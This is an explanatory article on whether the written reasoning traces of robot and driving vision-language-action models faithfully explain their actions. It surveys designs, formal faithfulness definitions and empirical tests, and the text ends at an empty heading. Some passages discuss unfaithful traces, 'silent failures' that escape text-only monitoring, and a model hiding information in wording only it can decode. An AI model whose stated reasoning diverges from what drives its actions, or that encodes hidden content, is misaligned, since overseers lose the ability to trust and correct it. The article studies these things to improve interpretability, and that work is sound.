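# Chain-of-Thought Reasoning and Modular Policies as Ways to Make Robot Control Interpretable

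## How robots are made to show their reasoning

A robot policy is the function that turns what a robot observes into what it does next. Today it is usually a neural network, and the people who train it can seldom tell from its inner workings why the robot moved an arm left instead of right, or why it braked. To address this, some engineers train the policy to write out its reasoning in ordinary language before it moves. Others divide the policy into parts with separate jobs that pass each other plans, programs or labels a person can read. Developers describe both designs as ways to make robot control interpretable, meaning that someone could learn from the text why the robot acts as it does. Self-driving cars are also robots with policies, and researchers have run the most detailed tests on them.

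### From camera image to motion

*Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale et al., 2025) defines a policy as π(a | ℓ, o), the probability of an action a given a plain-language instruction ℓ and an observation o, which may combine camera images with readings of the robot's joints. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy of this form built on a vision-language model, a network trained on internet images and text to answer questions about pictures. Researchers train that network further on recordings of robots performing tasks so that it outputs actions.

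The usual method is to treat motion as text. *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zawalski, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works in OpenVLA, an open-source VLA with about seven billion parameters. At each step, a typical robot arm needs seven numbers: three to shift the gripper, three to rotate it and one to open or close it. OpenVLA divides the range of each number into 256 bins and assigns each bin a token, the unit of text that language models process. The network then predicts each movement as a sequence of seven tokens, one at a time, as a chatbot predicts words.

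Tokens suit a car less well, because a car needs a smooth path quickly. Alpamayo R1, a driving model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, learns with discrete tokens but uses a separate decoder for the final step. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), this decoder uses flow matching, a method that starts from random numbers and shifts them in a few steps toward a path that fits the scene. The path has 64 points, ten for each second of driving. Sensor noise had spoiled earlier attempts to learn the positions directly, so the network predicts acceleration and curvature at each point, and a simple model of vehicle motion converts these into positions.

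Neither route includes a step that a person can read. The network converts the image into vectors, puts them through billions of multiplications, and outputs seven numbers or a curve. Suppose the instruction mentions a screwdriver and the arm reaches for a hammer. The seven numbers would look the same whether the network had mistaken one tool for the other or had ignored the noun and reached for the nearest object. An end-to-end policy, which engineers train as a single network from observation to action with no readable step required in between, leaves this kind of failure unexplained.

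### Getting a robot to write before it moves

Language models could write plans for robots before anyone trained them to. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 and Codex, two large models from OpenAI, one worked example and the name of a household task such as "make breakfast". The models listed sensible steps with no further training, though only the larger ones could do this. But the simulated home used for testing could execute only 18% of the plans, because the models wrote free text and the simulator accepted a fixed set of actions. Matching each step to the nearest permitted action raised the figure to 79%, but human judges found the resulting plans somewhat less correct.

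A few months later, *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) replaced the free text with a fixed list of skills, each with a short description like "find a sponge". Its system, SayCan, ran on a mobile robot in a real kitchen. For every skill, SayCan multiplies two probabilities. A language model estimates how likely the description is to be a useful next step for the instruction, and a separately trained network estimates how likely the skill is to succeed in the present scene. The robot performs the skill with the highest product, adds it to the plan and repeats the process. If no apple is in view, "pick up the apple" gets a low probability of success, however well it suits the instruction. Ahn and colleagues called the resulting plan interpretable, but this applies only to the sequence of named skills, because an ordinary neural network carries out each skill by turning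 images into arm movements.

Embodied chain of thought extends the written reasoning closer to the robot's movements. "Chain of thought" refers to the intermediate steps a language model writes before its answer, and a reasoning trace, in robotics, is the text a policy generates before its action. Zawalski and colleagues trained OpenVLA to produce a trace with these parts in a fixed order: the task restated, a plan, the current subtask, a movement in words, the position of the gripper in the image, and a labelled box around each object. For a robot that is holding a carrot and has to put it in a red bowl, one trace lists four steps, states that the grasp is complete and gives the bowl as the next destination. Because the bowl is to the right, the trace ends the movement part with "Move right". The policy generates the action tokens directly after the trace. The reasoning version generates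 about 350 tokens per step, compared with 7 for OpenVLA without reasoning.

GPT-3 needed only a prompt to reason step by step, but VLAs need training, mainly because they are smaller. The language model inside OpenVLA has seven billion parameters, and small open models of that generation reasoned poorly when simply asked to. Training on robot data also makes a VLA lose its ability to converse, which leaves little for a prompt to draw on. A plan in words alone also does not help much with grasping. Zawalski and colleagues wanted the text to tie the network to particular pixels, which ordinary language models do not normally do. Chen and colleagues state as a general rule that prompting alone usually cannot draw reasoning out of a VLA.

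Training needs examples, and recordings of robots do not come with reasons attached. Writing them by hand for millions of frames was out of the question, so Zawalski and colleagues had other models do it:

1. A vision-language model describes the scene in each image.
2. An object detector takes the description and the instruction and draws a box around everything they mention.
3. A program looks at how the arm actually moved over the next four time steps and picks one of 729 stock phrases for the movement.
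4. Two further vision models locate the gripper in the image.
5. Gemini, Google's language model, receives the instruction, the scene description and the movement phrases. It writes the plan, assigns a subtask to each step and briefly explains each movement.

The whole process covered more than 2.5 million steps of recorded robot motion and took seven days.

In step five, Gemini was given a movement that a person had made by steering the arm by remote control, and it wrote a rationale for that movement. Nobody had asked the person for their reasons. The policy then learned to imitate these rationales, which teaches it what a sensible reason looks like. It may also learn to use the reason when it picks the action, but nothing in the data guarantees this.

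NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* addresses a related problem in driving data. Annotators who watch a whole clip tend to cite events that had not yet happened when the driver decided, and many existing datasets give sunny weather or wide roads as reasons for a manoeuvre. *Alpamayo-R1* therefore fixes the moment of decision first and allows only evidence from before it. Human labellers or an automatic pipeline then tie the reasoning trace to a closed list of decisions, such as yielding or changing lane, with at most one for speed and one for steering. The resulting rationale is more disciplined, but it still doesn't come from the driver. *VLA-Thinker* (2026) follows the same general recipe of starting with synthetic embodied reasoning data. It then adds reinforcement learning that rewards the policy when the task succeeds, and it lets the model return to the image for more detail in the middle of a trace.

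### Turning on a stove

DeepThinkVLA, a policy with 2.9 billion parameters, is a useful example because its reasoning trace is short and in plain English. Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DeepThinkVLA*, labelled its training data in two passes. First, software identified the frames where the gripper opened or closed, which often mark the boundary between subtasks, and a large cloud-based model wrote the reasoning text for them. Then a smaller model, fine-tuned on the results, wrote the text for all the frames in between. Under the cloud model's prompt, the text could be at most fifty words, had to include a location tag for every relevant object, and could not explicitly state that the previous step had succeeded or failed.

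*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) shows what the trained policy generates at the start of the task "turn on the stove". A vision encoder converts a camera image of a simulated tabletop into tokens, which the language model receives together with that four-word instruction.

It then generates the trace one token at a time. The trace begins with "This is the initial frame" and describes a stove at the right-middle of the picture, with a knob that has to move for the stove to come on. It describes the robot arm as being at top-center, close to the stove and ready. It lists rotating the knob as the immediate goal and ends with the command "Turn the knob on the stove." The formulaic opening and the location tags clearly reflect the cloud model's instructions.

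After the trace, the system appends seventy empty positions for the actions, with seven numbers for each of ten time steps. The network fills all seventy in a single pass, choosing each number from 2,048 values between −1 and 1, spaced about a thousandth apart. The robot carries out the ten actions, then the policy receives a new image and generates a new trace and a new chunk of ten actions.

The trace stops at the subgoal. It gives no distance, angle or grip, so a reader learns that the robot is about to turn a knob but not how the seventy numbers will achieve it. While the network computes those numbers, it has access to the trace, the image and the instruction all at once. The trace can therefore affect how the arm moves, but the network could also produce the movement from the image and the four-word instruction alone.

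### Splitting the policy into parts

A modular policy is meant to prevent that bypass through its structure. It consists of parts with separate jobs, typically a planner, a perception system and a set of skills, which communicate through defined interfaces. An interface is whatever one part passes to the next, which can be a sentence, a program, an image or a vector. The idea is older than VLAs. Self-driving cars long used separate perception, prediction and planning software connected by hand-designed data formats.

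SayCan uses a language model as its planner and trained networks as its skills. The planner can affect the arm only by selecting a skill, so the line "pick up the sponge" in the plan is what started the next movement. An observer can also look up how the other skills scored. But the plan and scores don't show why the language model preferred that skill, or what the skill does once it starts.

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ORION*, object to driving systems in which a language model passes a readable command like "turn left" to a separate path planner, because engineers cannot train the two parts together toward a better path. Their own system, ORION, looks modular because it has a vision module, a language model and a planner. But the language model passes the planner a single "planning token", a vector that people cannot read, and the team trains all the parts jointly. NVIDIA calls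 Alpamayo R1 modular chiefly because developers can swap in a different vision-language model. The label "modular" is therefore a poor guide to whether people can inspect a system, which depends on what its modules pass to one another.

### What a reader might want from the text

People who ask for transparency can want quite different things, and a design may provide only some of them. Zawalski and colleagues report a failure that shows the differences. When told to pick up a screwdriver, their robot went for a hammer, and its reasoning trace contained a box around the hammer labeled "screwdriver".

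Anyone can follow this account, but it is true only if the wrong label is what sent the arm to the hammer. Zawalski and colleagues think this is likely, since traces and movements tended to match in their trials, but they concede that a policy could write one plan and carry out another. A third goal is to let people correct the robot. In the same trials, an operator could interrupt and type something like "no, the screwdriver is in the back right corner". ChatGPT then rewrote the trace, and the policy continued from the new version for five steps. Such corrections work only if the robot's actions respond to the edited text, but they do not require every unedited trace to be true. Finally, an engineer may want to find the faulty part. The mislabelled box suggests that the fault is in object recognition rather than grasping. In a modular policy, the engineer could test or replace the recogniser,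 but a single network has no separate recogniser to remove.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional from faithful reasoning in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*. Reasoning is functional if it improves task performance, regardless of what it reveals. In one of Yin and colleagues' simulated runs, DeepThinkVLA drops a pack of butter, generates a trace repeating that the butter has to go in the basket, and picks it up again, while a comparison policy without reasoning keeps repeating a failed grasp. The reasoning is functional if generating such traces makes the policy succeed more often.

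Reasoning is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the action. Foutter and colleagues give the example of a car that meets a fallen tree. Its reasoning trace contains three facts: the tree blocks the lane, the next lane is clear, and the dashed line permits crossing. The car then changes lane. For the trace to be faithful, those facts must have determined the manoeuvre, so without the tree the car should drive straight on.

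Plausible reasoning is reasoning that a reader finds convincing. A delivery robot might halt at a kerb and display a message that it is waiting for a cyclist. A passer-by who sees the cyclist would find the message convincing, even if the robot halts at every kerb whether or not a cyclist is there. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) traces the contrast between plausible and faithful explanations to the language researchers Jacovi and Goldberg, who argued that telling the two apart requires an intervention.

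A trace's accuracy is separate from its faithfulness. The hammer trace was wrong about the world, but it may have faithfully reflected the reasoning behind the robot's action. If so, the error was useful because it showed where that reasoning went wrong.

Engineering papers often skip over these distinctions. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026), a study of how to speed up NVIDIA's model, describes the reasoning as "correctly reflected" in the path that follows, as though the architecture guaranteed it. But *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (October 2026) found that existing driving evaluations still did not directly test whether the content of the reasoning text explains the path.

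### Where the tests take place, and on which models

Most tests with robot arms use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which an arm handles household objects according to a written instruction. It has four main suites of ten tasks each. Trinh and colleagues found from the task files that the suites differ in how much their tasks depend on the instruction.

| LIBERO suite | What the tasks look like | What the instruction has to supply |
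|---|---|---|
| Goal | One scene, ten different goals | The goal itself |
| Spatial | Always a bowl onto a plate | Which of two identical bowls |
| Object | Always something into a basket | Which object |
| Long | Ten goals, mostly with several stages | Little, since the scene settles the task |

A policy can do well on the Long suite while nearly ignoring language, so damaging its reasoning trace may not visibly lower its performance there. Text matters most in the Goal suite.

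LIBERO-Plus repeats LIBERO tasks under seven kinds of disturbance: camera angle, the robot's starting position, instruction wording, lighting, background, sensor noise and object layout. VLABench is another simulated benchmark for robot arms, with tasks that require common sense or several steps of planning. BridgeData V2 contains about 60,000 real demonstrations, which people recorded by steering a small WidowX arm remotely. Zawalski and colleagues trained on it, and they and others use the same arm for physical trials. CARLA is a driving simulator in which the car's movements change what its cameras show next.

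Four models recur in the tests. DeepThinkVLA is the arm policy from the stove example, and the other three are driving models. ORION generates its trace by answering three rounds of questions, about the scene, the important objects and the driving decision, before it passes the planning token to the planner. Its training data came from CARLA, with question-and-answer text generated by another vision-language model. Alpamayo R1 writes a free-form trace, and its path decoder uses both the camera features and the language model's stored internal state for that trace. Alpamayo 1.5 has the same architecture but a stronger vision-language model, more training data and an extra round of reinforcement learning to make its text and actions consistent. Both Alpamayo models were trained on NVIDIA's recordings of real roads, so CARLA's rendered streets are unfamiliar to them. Nguyen and colleagues, who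 tested all three driving models in CARLA, suspect that this weakens the Alpamayo models' vision and gives the text more influence than it would have on a real road.

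## What a written reason must do to explain an action

Suppose a driving model writes that it will slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, and the car then slows down. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* separates this explanation into two claims, that the stated reason contributed to the braking and that the pedestrian was a real cause of it. One claim can be true while the other is false. The camera image might trigger both the sentence and the braking, in which case the sentence is true but has no effect on the braking. Or the sentence might trigger the braking, but the model wrote it in response to the zebra stripes and would have written it even if nobody were there.

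### The path around the text

Let o stand for everything the policy observes, including the instruction, z for the reasoning trace and a for the action. A policy that writes before it acts produces a trace and an action together with probability

p(a, z | o) = p(a | z, o) · p(z | o)

Foutter and colleagues start from the equation p(a, z | o) = p(a | z, o) p(z | o). The first factor is the probability of taking action a given the trace z and the observation o, and the second is the probability of writing that trace given the observation. The equation is the ordinary rule for splitting a joint probability, so it holds for any policy that outputs a text and an action, even if the text has no effect on the action. In that case p(a | z, o) equals p(a | o) for every z, and an engineer could replace the trace with unrelated text without changing the robot's movement. This can happen because the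 first factor includes o, which lets the observation influence the action directly rather than through the trace.

In Alpamayo 1.5, the decoder that generates the car's trajectory has a direct route around the trace, because it also uses the vectors stored for the camera images, the car's recent motion and the prompt. In *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) looked for parts of the network they could delete to make it faster, using 100 driving clips to estimate how much removing each part would damage the text and the trajectory. In the late layers, the text depended mostly on the processing of text tokens, while the trajectory still depended on images, text and recent motion. The trained model therefore seems to use the direct route, though these are gradient-based estimates made without changing any traces.

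Even if the decoder has no access to the images, it can still receive visual detail that the words of the trace leave out. The network uses the images when it computes the stored vectors for those words, so the vectors can contain that detail. To make the text the only route, engineers would have to pass on only the words and encode them again without the images.

### A chain with no way around

Foutter and colleagues set out what a policy without the direct path would look like. They divide the trace into a scene description z₁, a justification of the manoeuvre z₂, and a decision z₃ that consists of one label for speed and one for steering. Each step depends only on the step before it:

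p(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) · p(z₂ | z₁) · p(z₃ | z₂) · p(a | z₃)

The observation now appears only at the start, so a fact in the camera image can affect the wheels only if it passes into the description, then into the justification, and then into the labels.

Probabilities alone don't settle what causes what, so Foutter and colleagues add a definition based on intervention, which they call mechanistic faithfulness. An experimenter overwrites step k of the trace with some other content z′ and leaves the observation and the earlier steps alone. The policy is mechanistically faithful if the action then has exactly the distribution that results from generating the remaining steps from z′, and the action from the last of them:

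p(a | do(z_k = z′), o, earlier steps) = the average of p(a | z₃) over the steps generated from z′

The "do" marks a value that someone set from outside, rather than one that occurred on its own. If the decision was to keep the lane and the experimenter changes it to a right turn, the car must turn right, and the sight of a straight road must not be able to override that change. They contrast this with behavioural faithfulness, which an observer can assess from recorded traces without intervening.

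This standard is more demanding than it first appears. The paper's list of decisions has eight entries for speed and twelve for steering, which makes 96 combinations, or a little under seven bits. The action is a six-second path of 24 points, each with two coordinates and a heading, so it contains 72 numbers. If the path depended only on the labels, a car on a straight motorway and a car entering a bend would draw from the same set of paths whenever both were labelled as lane keeping at steady speed, and one of them would leave the road. No policy can follow the chain with this vocabulary and keep the car on the road, and the paper's own planner generates the path from the image as well as the trace. I would treat the chain as an ideal to compare policies with rather than a design to build.

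Something close to it exists for language models. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write a trace from a question and then answer from the trace alone, with the question removed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it answered 57.1% correctly, against 63.3% for a version that still had the question. On the broader exam questions of MMLU, the figures were 55.5% and 68.7%. A mathematics question is a few lines of text, so a trace can restate whatever it needs from the question, but it cannot restate a camera image of a junction in the same way.

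Viteri and colleagues also concede that a text can be a model's only source for the answer and still be unreadable, since the model could in principle hide the answer in odd wording that only it can decode. But they report that other models could use the traces too, including GPT-2, an old model too weak to work out an elaborate code.

### Five checks and what they prove

Overwriting every step of every trace is impractical during training. Foutter and colleagues therefore derive five checks that need only the recorded observation, trace and action:

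1. Does the scene description fit the image?
2. Does the justification follow from the description?
3. Do the decision labels follow from the justification?
4. Does the path carry out the decision?
5. Does the path carry out the justification?

Each check scores one or zero, and the trace's overall score is their product, so a single failure makes it zero. The fifth check catches failures that the third and fourth miss. Suppose the justification gives a cyclist as the reason to brake hard, the speed label is the vague "speed adaptation", and the path slows the car by two kilometres an hour. The label fits the justification and the path fits the label, but the car has not braked hard.

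They then prove that a mechanistically faithful policy always passes all five checks, provided the judge of consistency never errs. The policy generates each step from the one before it alone, so each step expresses what follows from the previous one, and the judge accepts the pair. The justification and the path are not neighbouring steps, but they are connected only through the decision, so everything in the path must trace back to the justification. All five scores are therefore one, which makes their product one as well.

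The proof is short because it assumes that every link already preserves the meaning of the words. This assumption excludes, for example, a policy in which the label "turn right" always produces a left turn, and does so through the label alone. Such a policy is mechanistically faithful, because overwriting the label changes the path exactly as the definition requires, but it fails the fourth check. The fifth check requires an action to carry out the justification, which is a stronger condition than being traceable to it. If the justification calls for walking pace and no label on the list expresses walking pace, that detail is lost at the decision step, and a policy that follows the chain perfectly can still drive too fast.

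Even if all the assumptions hold, failing a check counts against a trace, but passing does not show that the trace is faithful. Foutter and colleagues state that a policy can write a trace that passes every check while it computes the action directly from the image. They use the checks to grade driving traces and to reward a policy during training, and this limit applies to both uses.

The same limit applies to simpler measures of agreement. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines an "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap" as the mismatch between a robot's written plan and the physical outcome of its actions. Closing that gap helps people near the robot, because they can then use the text to predict its movement. But a policy could also close the gap by fitting the text to a movement that the image had already determined.

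### Two policies with the same record

A toy example with invented numbers shows that agreement can completely hide the difference. The trace always reports correctly whether the scene contains a pedestrian. The table gives the probability that each of two policies brakes, including when the image and text are mismatched, which never happens without intervention.

| Image | Text | Policy A brakes | Policy B brakes |
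|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Pedestrian | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Pedestrian | Clear road | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Clear road | Pedestrian | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Clear road | Clear road | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Because the trace is always right, ordinary driving produces only the top and bottom rows, where the policies are identical. Both brake for 95% of pedestrians and drive on in 95% of empty scenes. Text and action therefore agree 95% of the time under either policy, and the two would be indistinguishable even in a million hours of recordings.

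An experimenter can produce the cases in the middle rows by editing the text. With a pedestrian in view, changing the text to "clear road" lowers policy A's chance of braking from 0.95 to 0.90 and policy B's from 0.95 to 0.05. On an empty road, adding a pedestrian to the text raises A's chance of braking from 0.05 to 0.10 and B's from 0.05 to 0.95. Each edit changes the chance of braking by 0.05 for A and 0.90 for B.

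The standard names for these quantities come from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013). The total effect of a pedestrian on braking is 0.90 in both policies. The controlled direct effect is the effect of changing the image while holding the text fixed, which is 0.85 for A and zero for B. The natural indirect effect is the effect of keeping the image of the empty road but supplying the text the policy would have written if a pedestrian had been there, which is 0.05 for A and 0.90 for B.

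In medicine, the natural effects are hard to measure. To learn how much of a drug's benefit comes through the aspirin that patients take for its side effects, a doctor would have to know how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken if treated, which means observing the same patient with and without the drug. The effects are much easier to measure in a robot policy, because an engineer can run it twice on the same image, with the same random numbers, and change only the trace.

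Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, divide the requirement on a language model's trace into sufficiency, completeness and necessity. A trace is sufficient if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer. Both toy policies leave about 0.29 bits, compared with one bit for a coin toss. A trace is complete if the input adds almost no information about the answer once the trace is known. Both policies also meet this condition, because image and trace never disagree in the record. A trace is necessary if the answer depends causally on it. Only necessity distinguishes policy A from policy B, and Jia and colleagues point out that reading transcripts, however many, cannot establish it.

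Real models do behave like policy A. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested twelve language models on tasks where a fixed rule turns the intermediate steps into the answer, such as adding up a marking rubric to get a grade. They measured how often a model's answer followed from its own steps, then edited the steps and measured how often the answer was right by the rule both before and after the edit. On three of the four tasks, the second figure was about 18 to 23 percentage points lower on average. The largest model, with 235 billion parameters, fell from 74% to 16% on tracing the execution of short programs. Somov and colleagues suspect that a model relies less on the written steps when it is good enough to work out the answer directly. If so, better models may not be more transparent. The models also followed edits that introduced a mistake more often than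 edits that repaired one. If robots share this pattern, they would follow an operator's corrections less often than edits that introduce mistakes.

Two driving models form a similar pair to A and B. Nguyen and colleagues found that ORION had the highest agreement between text and action, but its path did not follow the meaning of the text when the text was edited. Alpamayo 1.5's path did, even though its agreement was lower.

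None of this makes B the better driver. If the trace misses a pedestrian, A still brakes with probability 0.90, while B almost never does. A's direct path from the camera makes its trace a worse explanation, but it also protects people when the trace is wrong. But an operator who notices the missing pedestrian and adds it to the trace will stop B and barely affect A. I don't think there is a neutral way to choose between them, because the better choice depends on whether the trace or the camera path is more likely to be wrong, and on whether anyone is there to correct the text.

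### When the reason is a message between modules

In a modular policy the planner's message m takes the place of the trace. Suppose first that the skill receives the message and nothing else, like an arm that replays a stored motion for each command. Then

p(a, m | o) = p(a | m) · p(m | o)

and the message must carry all of the planner's influence, because there is no other connection. The wiring guarantees what an experimenter had to establish for policy B. In a further test by Somov and colleagues, the language models no longer worked out the final answer themselves and instead passed their steps to an external tool that applied the rule. Most of the gap disappeared. The tool could not fall back on the original question, since it never received it.

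As with SayCan's plans, the message still does not explain why it was produced or how the robot carries it out. "Fetch the sponge" might come from a spill on the counter or from a pattern in the planner's training data, and p(m | o), typically a large neural network, does not show which. How the skill then moves the arm depends on p(a | m).

Most useful skills also need a camera, so the action is drawn from p(a | m, o), which has the same form as the first factor in the equation for a policy that writes a trace. In SayCan (Ahn et al.), for example, a single network performs many image-based skills, taking the short description of the skill and the image as inputs. The network could in principle respond weakly to the word "sponge" and choose the movement mostly from the image.

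If designers try to avoid this by keeping the skills blind to the scene, the message must contain everything about the scene that the movement depends on. Choosing one skill from a library of 512 conveys at most log₂ 512 = 9 bits. Locating a cup to the nearest millimetre on a table half a metre square takes about 18 bits, and the message must also specify which way the handle points, how hard to grip and when to let go. OpenVLA's seven action tokens, with 256 options each, can carry 56 bits at every step. Their actual information content is lower because successive positions in a smooth movement are nearly the same, but a nine-bit message has to cover a whole skill.

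Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, describe the choice of interface as a trade-off between legibility and bandwidth. Text is the easiest to read, but it carries little information about pose and none about contact or timing. An image of the desired result adds the layout of the scene, including which objects should be touching, but not force or timing. A vector carries the most information, but people cannot read it. In the systems they survey, the planner runs seven to ten times a second and the fast network that moves the robot runs 120 to 200 times, so the robot makes at least a dozen adjustments for every new message. If a cup slips between messages, the robot can detect it only through its own sensors.

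The nine-bit limit applies to a fixed menu of skills, not to language in general. Embodied chain of thought already includes object positions in its traces as pixel coordinates, and Zhang and Deng propose skills with blanks for the planner to fill in, such as the angle of a slot or the force at which to stop. Messages like these reduce the information the camera has to supply. They are also harder for a person to check, because only someone who knows what the values should be can interpret a list of forces and angles.

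A requirement that robots could meet would cover only the choices that the text names. If a sponge and an apple are both on the counter, changing "sponge" to "apple" in the text should send the gripper to the apple, while the camera still supplies the apple's exact position. In symbols, if d(a) is the named choice that an action carries out, then p(d(a) | z, o) should equal p(d(a) | z), even though the full movement still depends on o. Policy B meets this condition for braking and policy A does not, although neither policy's text includes anything about how hard to press the pedal.

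## Checking reasoning traces against scenes and movements

The simplest test of a reasoning trace is to compare it with a record of the scene and of what the robot did next, without editing anything. A reader can catch mentions of objects that were not there, contradictory sentences, and announced movements that the robot never made. This comparison cannot distinguish Policies A and B, because their records were identical. Real traces are often wrong, though, and the comparison can still show how often.

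### One hazard at a time

Nguyen and colleagues at Uber tested ORION, Alpamayo R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 on short CARLA routes in clear weather with no other traffic. Each route contained one relevant object: a pedestrian, a stopped car, a traffic light or a stop sign. Each model drove every route three times. Three language models from different companies then read each reasoning trace, along with the object's true type and position. They judged by majority vote whether the trace mentioned the object, what colour it gave a traffic light, what driving action it stated, and whether it included anything that did not exist.

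All three driving models mentioned a car stopped in their lane at least 99% of the time. But when a pedestrian was in the lane 10 to 20 metres away, ORION mentioned the pedestrian in only 25% of its traces, compared with about 75% for both Alpamayo models. At the same distance, ORION mentioned practically all traffic lights, while the Alpamayo models mentioned about half or fewer. However, when ORION mentioned a traffic light that was red and within ten metres, it gave the right colour only 54% of the time.

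Omitting an object from a trace can also be correct. When a car stood in the next lane, 99% of Alpamayo 1.5's traces mentioned it from far away, but 72% did at 10 to 20 metres, by which point it was clearly not in the way. ORION's traces kept mentioning it. Nguyen and colleagues interpret the drop as Alpamayo 1.5 filtering out irrelevant objects.

With a pedestrian in the lane, ORION invented things far more often than the Alpamayo models did. Of its traces from beyond 20 metres, 72% contained something that did not exist, usually a vehicle, as did 60% of those from 10 to 20 metres. These figures exclude a nonexistent car 30 metres straight ahead, which ORION reported so often that the team filtered it out. The Alpamayo models invented something in 17 to 21% of traces in the same scenes, and in under 5% when the pedestrian was crossing. They did worst in scenes with a car in the next lane,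 where R1's rate reached 40%. The car was real, but the traces described it doing something it was not, such as overtaking.

The team also read 126 ORION traces by hand and found that 14.3% contradicted themselves, compared with under 0.2% for Alpamayo. One trace that ORION generated on an empty street lists a stationary car directly ahead, then recommends keeping speed because there are no other vehicles. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ORION because its three separate answers leave more room for contradiction than Alpamayo's single sentence. Alpamayo's traces are instead inconsistent over time, sometimes alternating between turning left and turning right from one step to the next.

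### Why agreement falls near the hazard

Nguyen and colleagues compared text with motion by classifying each as accelerating, holding speed or slowing down. Ambiguous cases could belong to two classes, and the text and motion counted as agreeing if they shared at least one. The team averaged agreement over distance rather than time, because otherwise ten seconds at a red light would count for more than the whole approach to it. The table gives the percentage agreement for some of the scenes.

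| Scene | Distance | ORION | Alpamayo R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | over 20 m | 100 | 91 | 94 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 10–20 m | 94 | 59 | 56 |
| Pedestrian crossing | under 10 m | 92 | 40 | 47 |
| Stopped car in lane | over 20 m | 100 | 87 | 96 |
| Stopped car in lane | 10–20 m | 92 | 64 | 13 |
| Pedestrian in lane | under 10 m | 79 | 100 | 100 |

Most of Alpamayo's low scores have a harmless cause. The Alpamayo models brake early and are already moving slowly well before they reach the pedestrian. They still output instructions to slow down while the car holds a low speed, and the scoring rules count this as a mismatch. A passenger who read "slow down for the pedestrian" in a slow-moving car would probably not feel misled. The rules do accept a steady speed as slowing down when the car is travelling below one metre per second.

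At speeds between two and four metres per second, the Alpamayo models held their speed in all but one of more than 4,500 cases, whether the text called for speeding up or slowing down. ORION usually sped up or slowed down as its text stated. Some of this gap may come from the measurement, which counted a car as changing speed only if its target speed differed from its current speed by more than 10%. If that target applies to the next tenth of a second, a car at three metres per second would have to brake quite hard to count as slowing down. ORION also ran under a different controller, so its targets may not be comparable.

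### Alpamayo on real roads

Alpamayo may make more errors in CARLA than on real roads like those it was trained on. In *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026) used real recordings instead. They ran Alpamayo R1 three times on each of 100 clips, changing only the random seed, for a total of 300 traces. Without human judges, a program searched each trace for words from ten categories of object and ten of action, then compared the objects with the dataset's automatic labels and the actions with the predicted path.

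The main result is a "reasoning fidelity" of 42.5%, computed on the 282 runs with usable labels. This is the average of two scores, 35.3% for how well the text matches the scene and 49.6% for how well the stated action matches the path. The abstract, however, presents the average as how often the text matches the scene.

The scene score is the number of objects that the trace and the labels share, divided by the number of relevant objects that appear in either. A trace loses points both for inventing objects and for leaving them out. Traces invented objects in only 25 cases (8.9%), so omissions must explain most of the low score. In 94 runs, a third of the total, the trace did not mention a pedestrian. But the program counted anyone within 30 metres ahead of or behind the car and 15 metres to either side, which would include a person on the pavement whom the car had already passed. Alpamayo's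 developers trained it to give the causes of a decision in one sentence. A trace that listed everyone on the street would score higher on this measure but explain the decision less well.

Mayumu and colleagues treat accuracy about the scene as part of faithfulness, but a trace can have either without the other, as the mislabelled hammer suggested. On an empty suburban road in CARLA, Alpamayo 1.5 described speed bumps and animals that did not exist and got stuck in all four trials. It finished the route when Nguyen and colleagues replaced that text, so the false descriptions were apparently part of the reason the car stopped.

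R1's predicted path always matched its text when the text described keeping the lane or nudging sideways, but did not match in 37.9% of the cases where the text described a stop. To count as a stop, the car had to be almost stationary by the end of the predicted path, which is only 6.4 seconds long, so a car braking gently for a distant red light would not qualify.

Runs with a fidelity score of at least 50% had an average path error of 1.69 metres, compared with 2.28 metres for the rest. This does not show that good text improves driving, since a simple scene is easier both to describe and to drive through.

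Mayumu and colleagues also blurred the front camera image and covered a tenth of it. The path changed in 97.7% of runs, and in 14.3% it changed while the text stayed the same. They call these cases silent failures because someone monitoring only the text would not notice them. They counted a response as faithful when both the text and the path changed. This criterion is too generous, because changing only the random seed had already changed the text in 88 of the 100 clips.

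Human readers give a better idea of how often Alpamayo's text is wrong. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, collected 150 traces and their paths from Alpamayo 1.5 as it drove through 3D reconstructions of real journeys. Two of them judged the text without looking at the path. They accepted a trace only if its claims about the scene were true, the manoeuvre it described was safe and its reason supported that manoeuvre. Fifty traces failed, 43 of them at least partly because of a false or unsupported claim about the scene. The judges accepted 40 of the 52 traces about following another car, but only 16 of the 42 about changing lanes.

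For each of the 100 acceptable traces, they then checked whether the path carried out the manoeuvre in the trace, and 26 paths did not. Seven of those 26 were unsafe, compared with two of the other 74. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning even when its cause is unknown. The team chose scenes for variety, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary driving. One person did most of the labelling. A second person independently checked only ten traces, and agreed on nine verdicts about the text and all ten about the path.

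### Left, right and bends in the road

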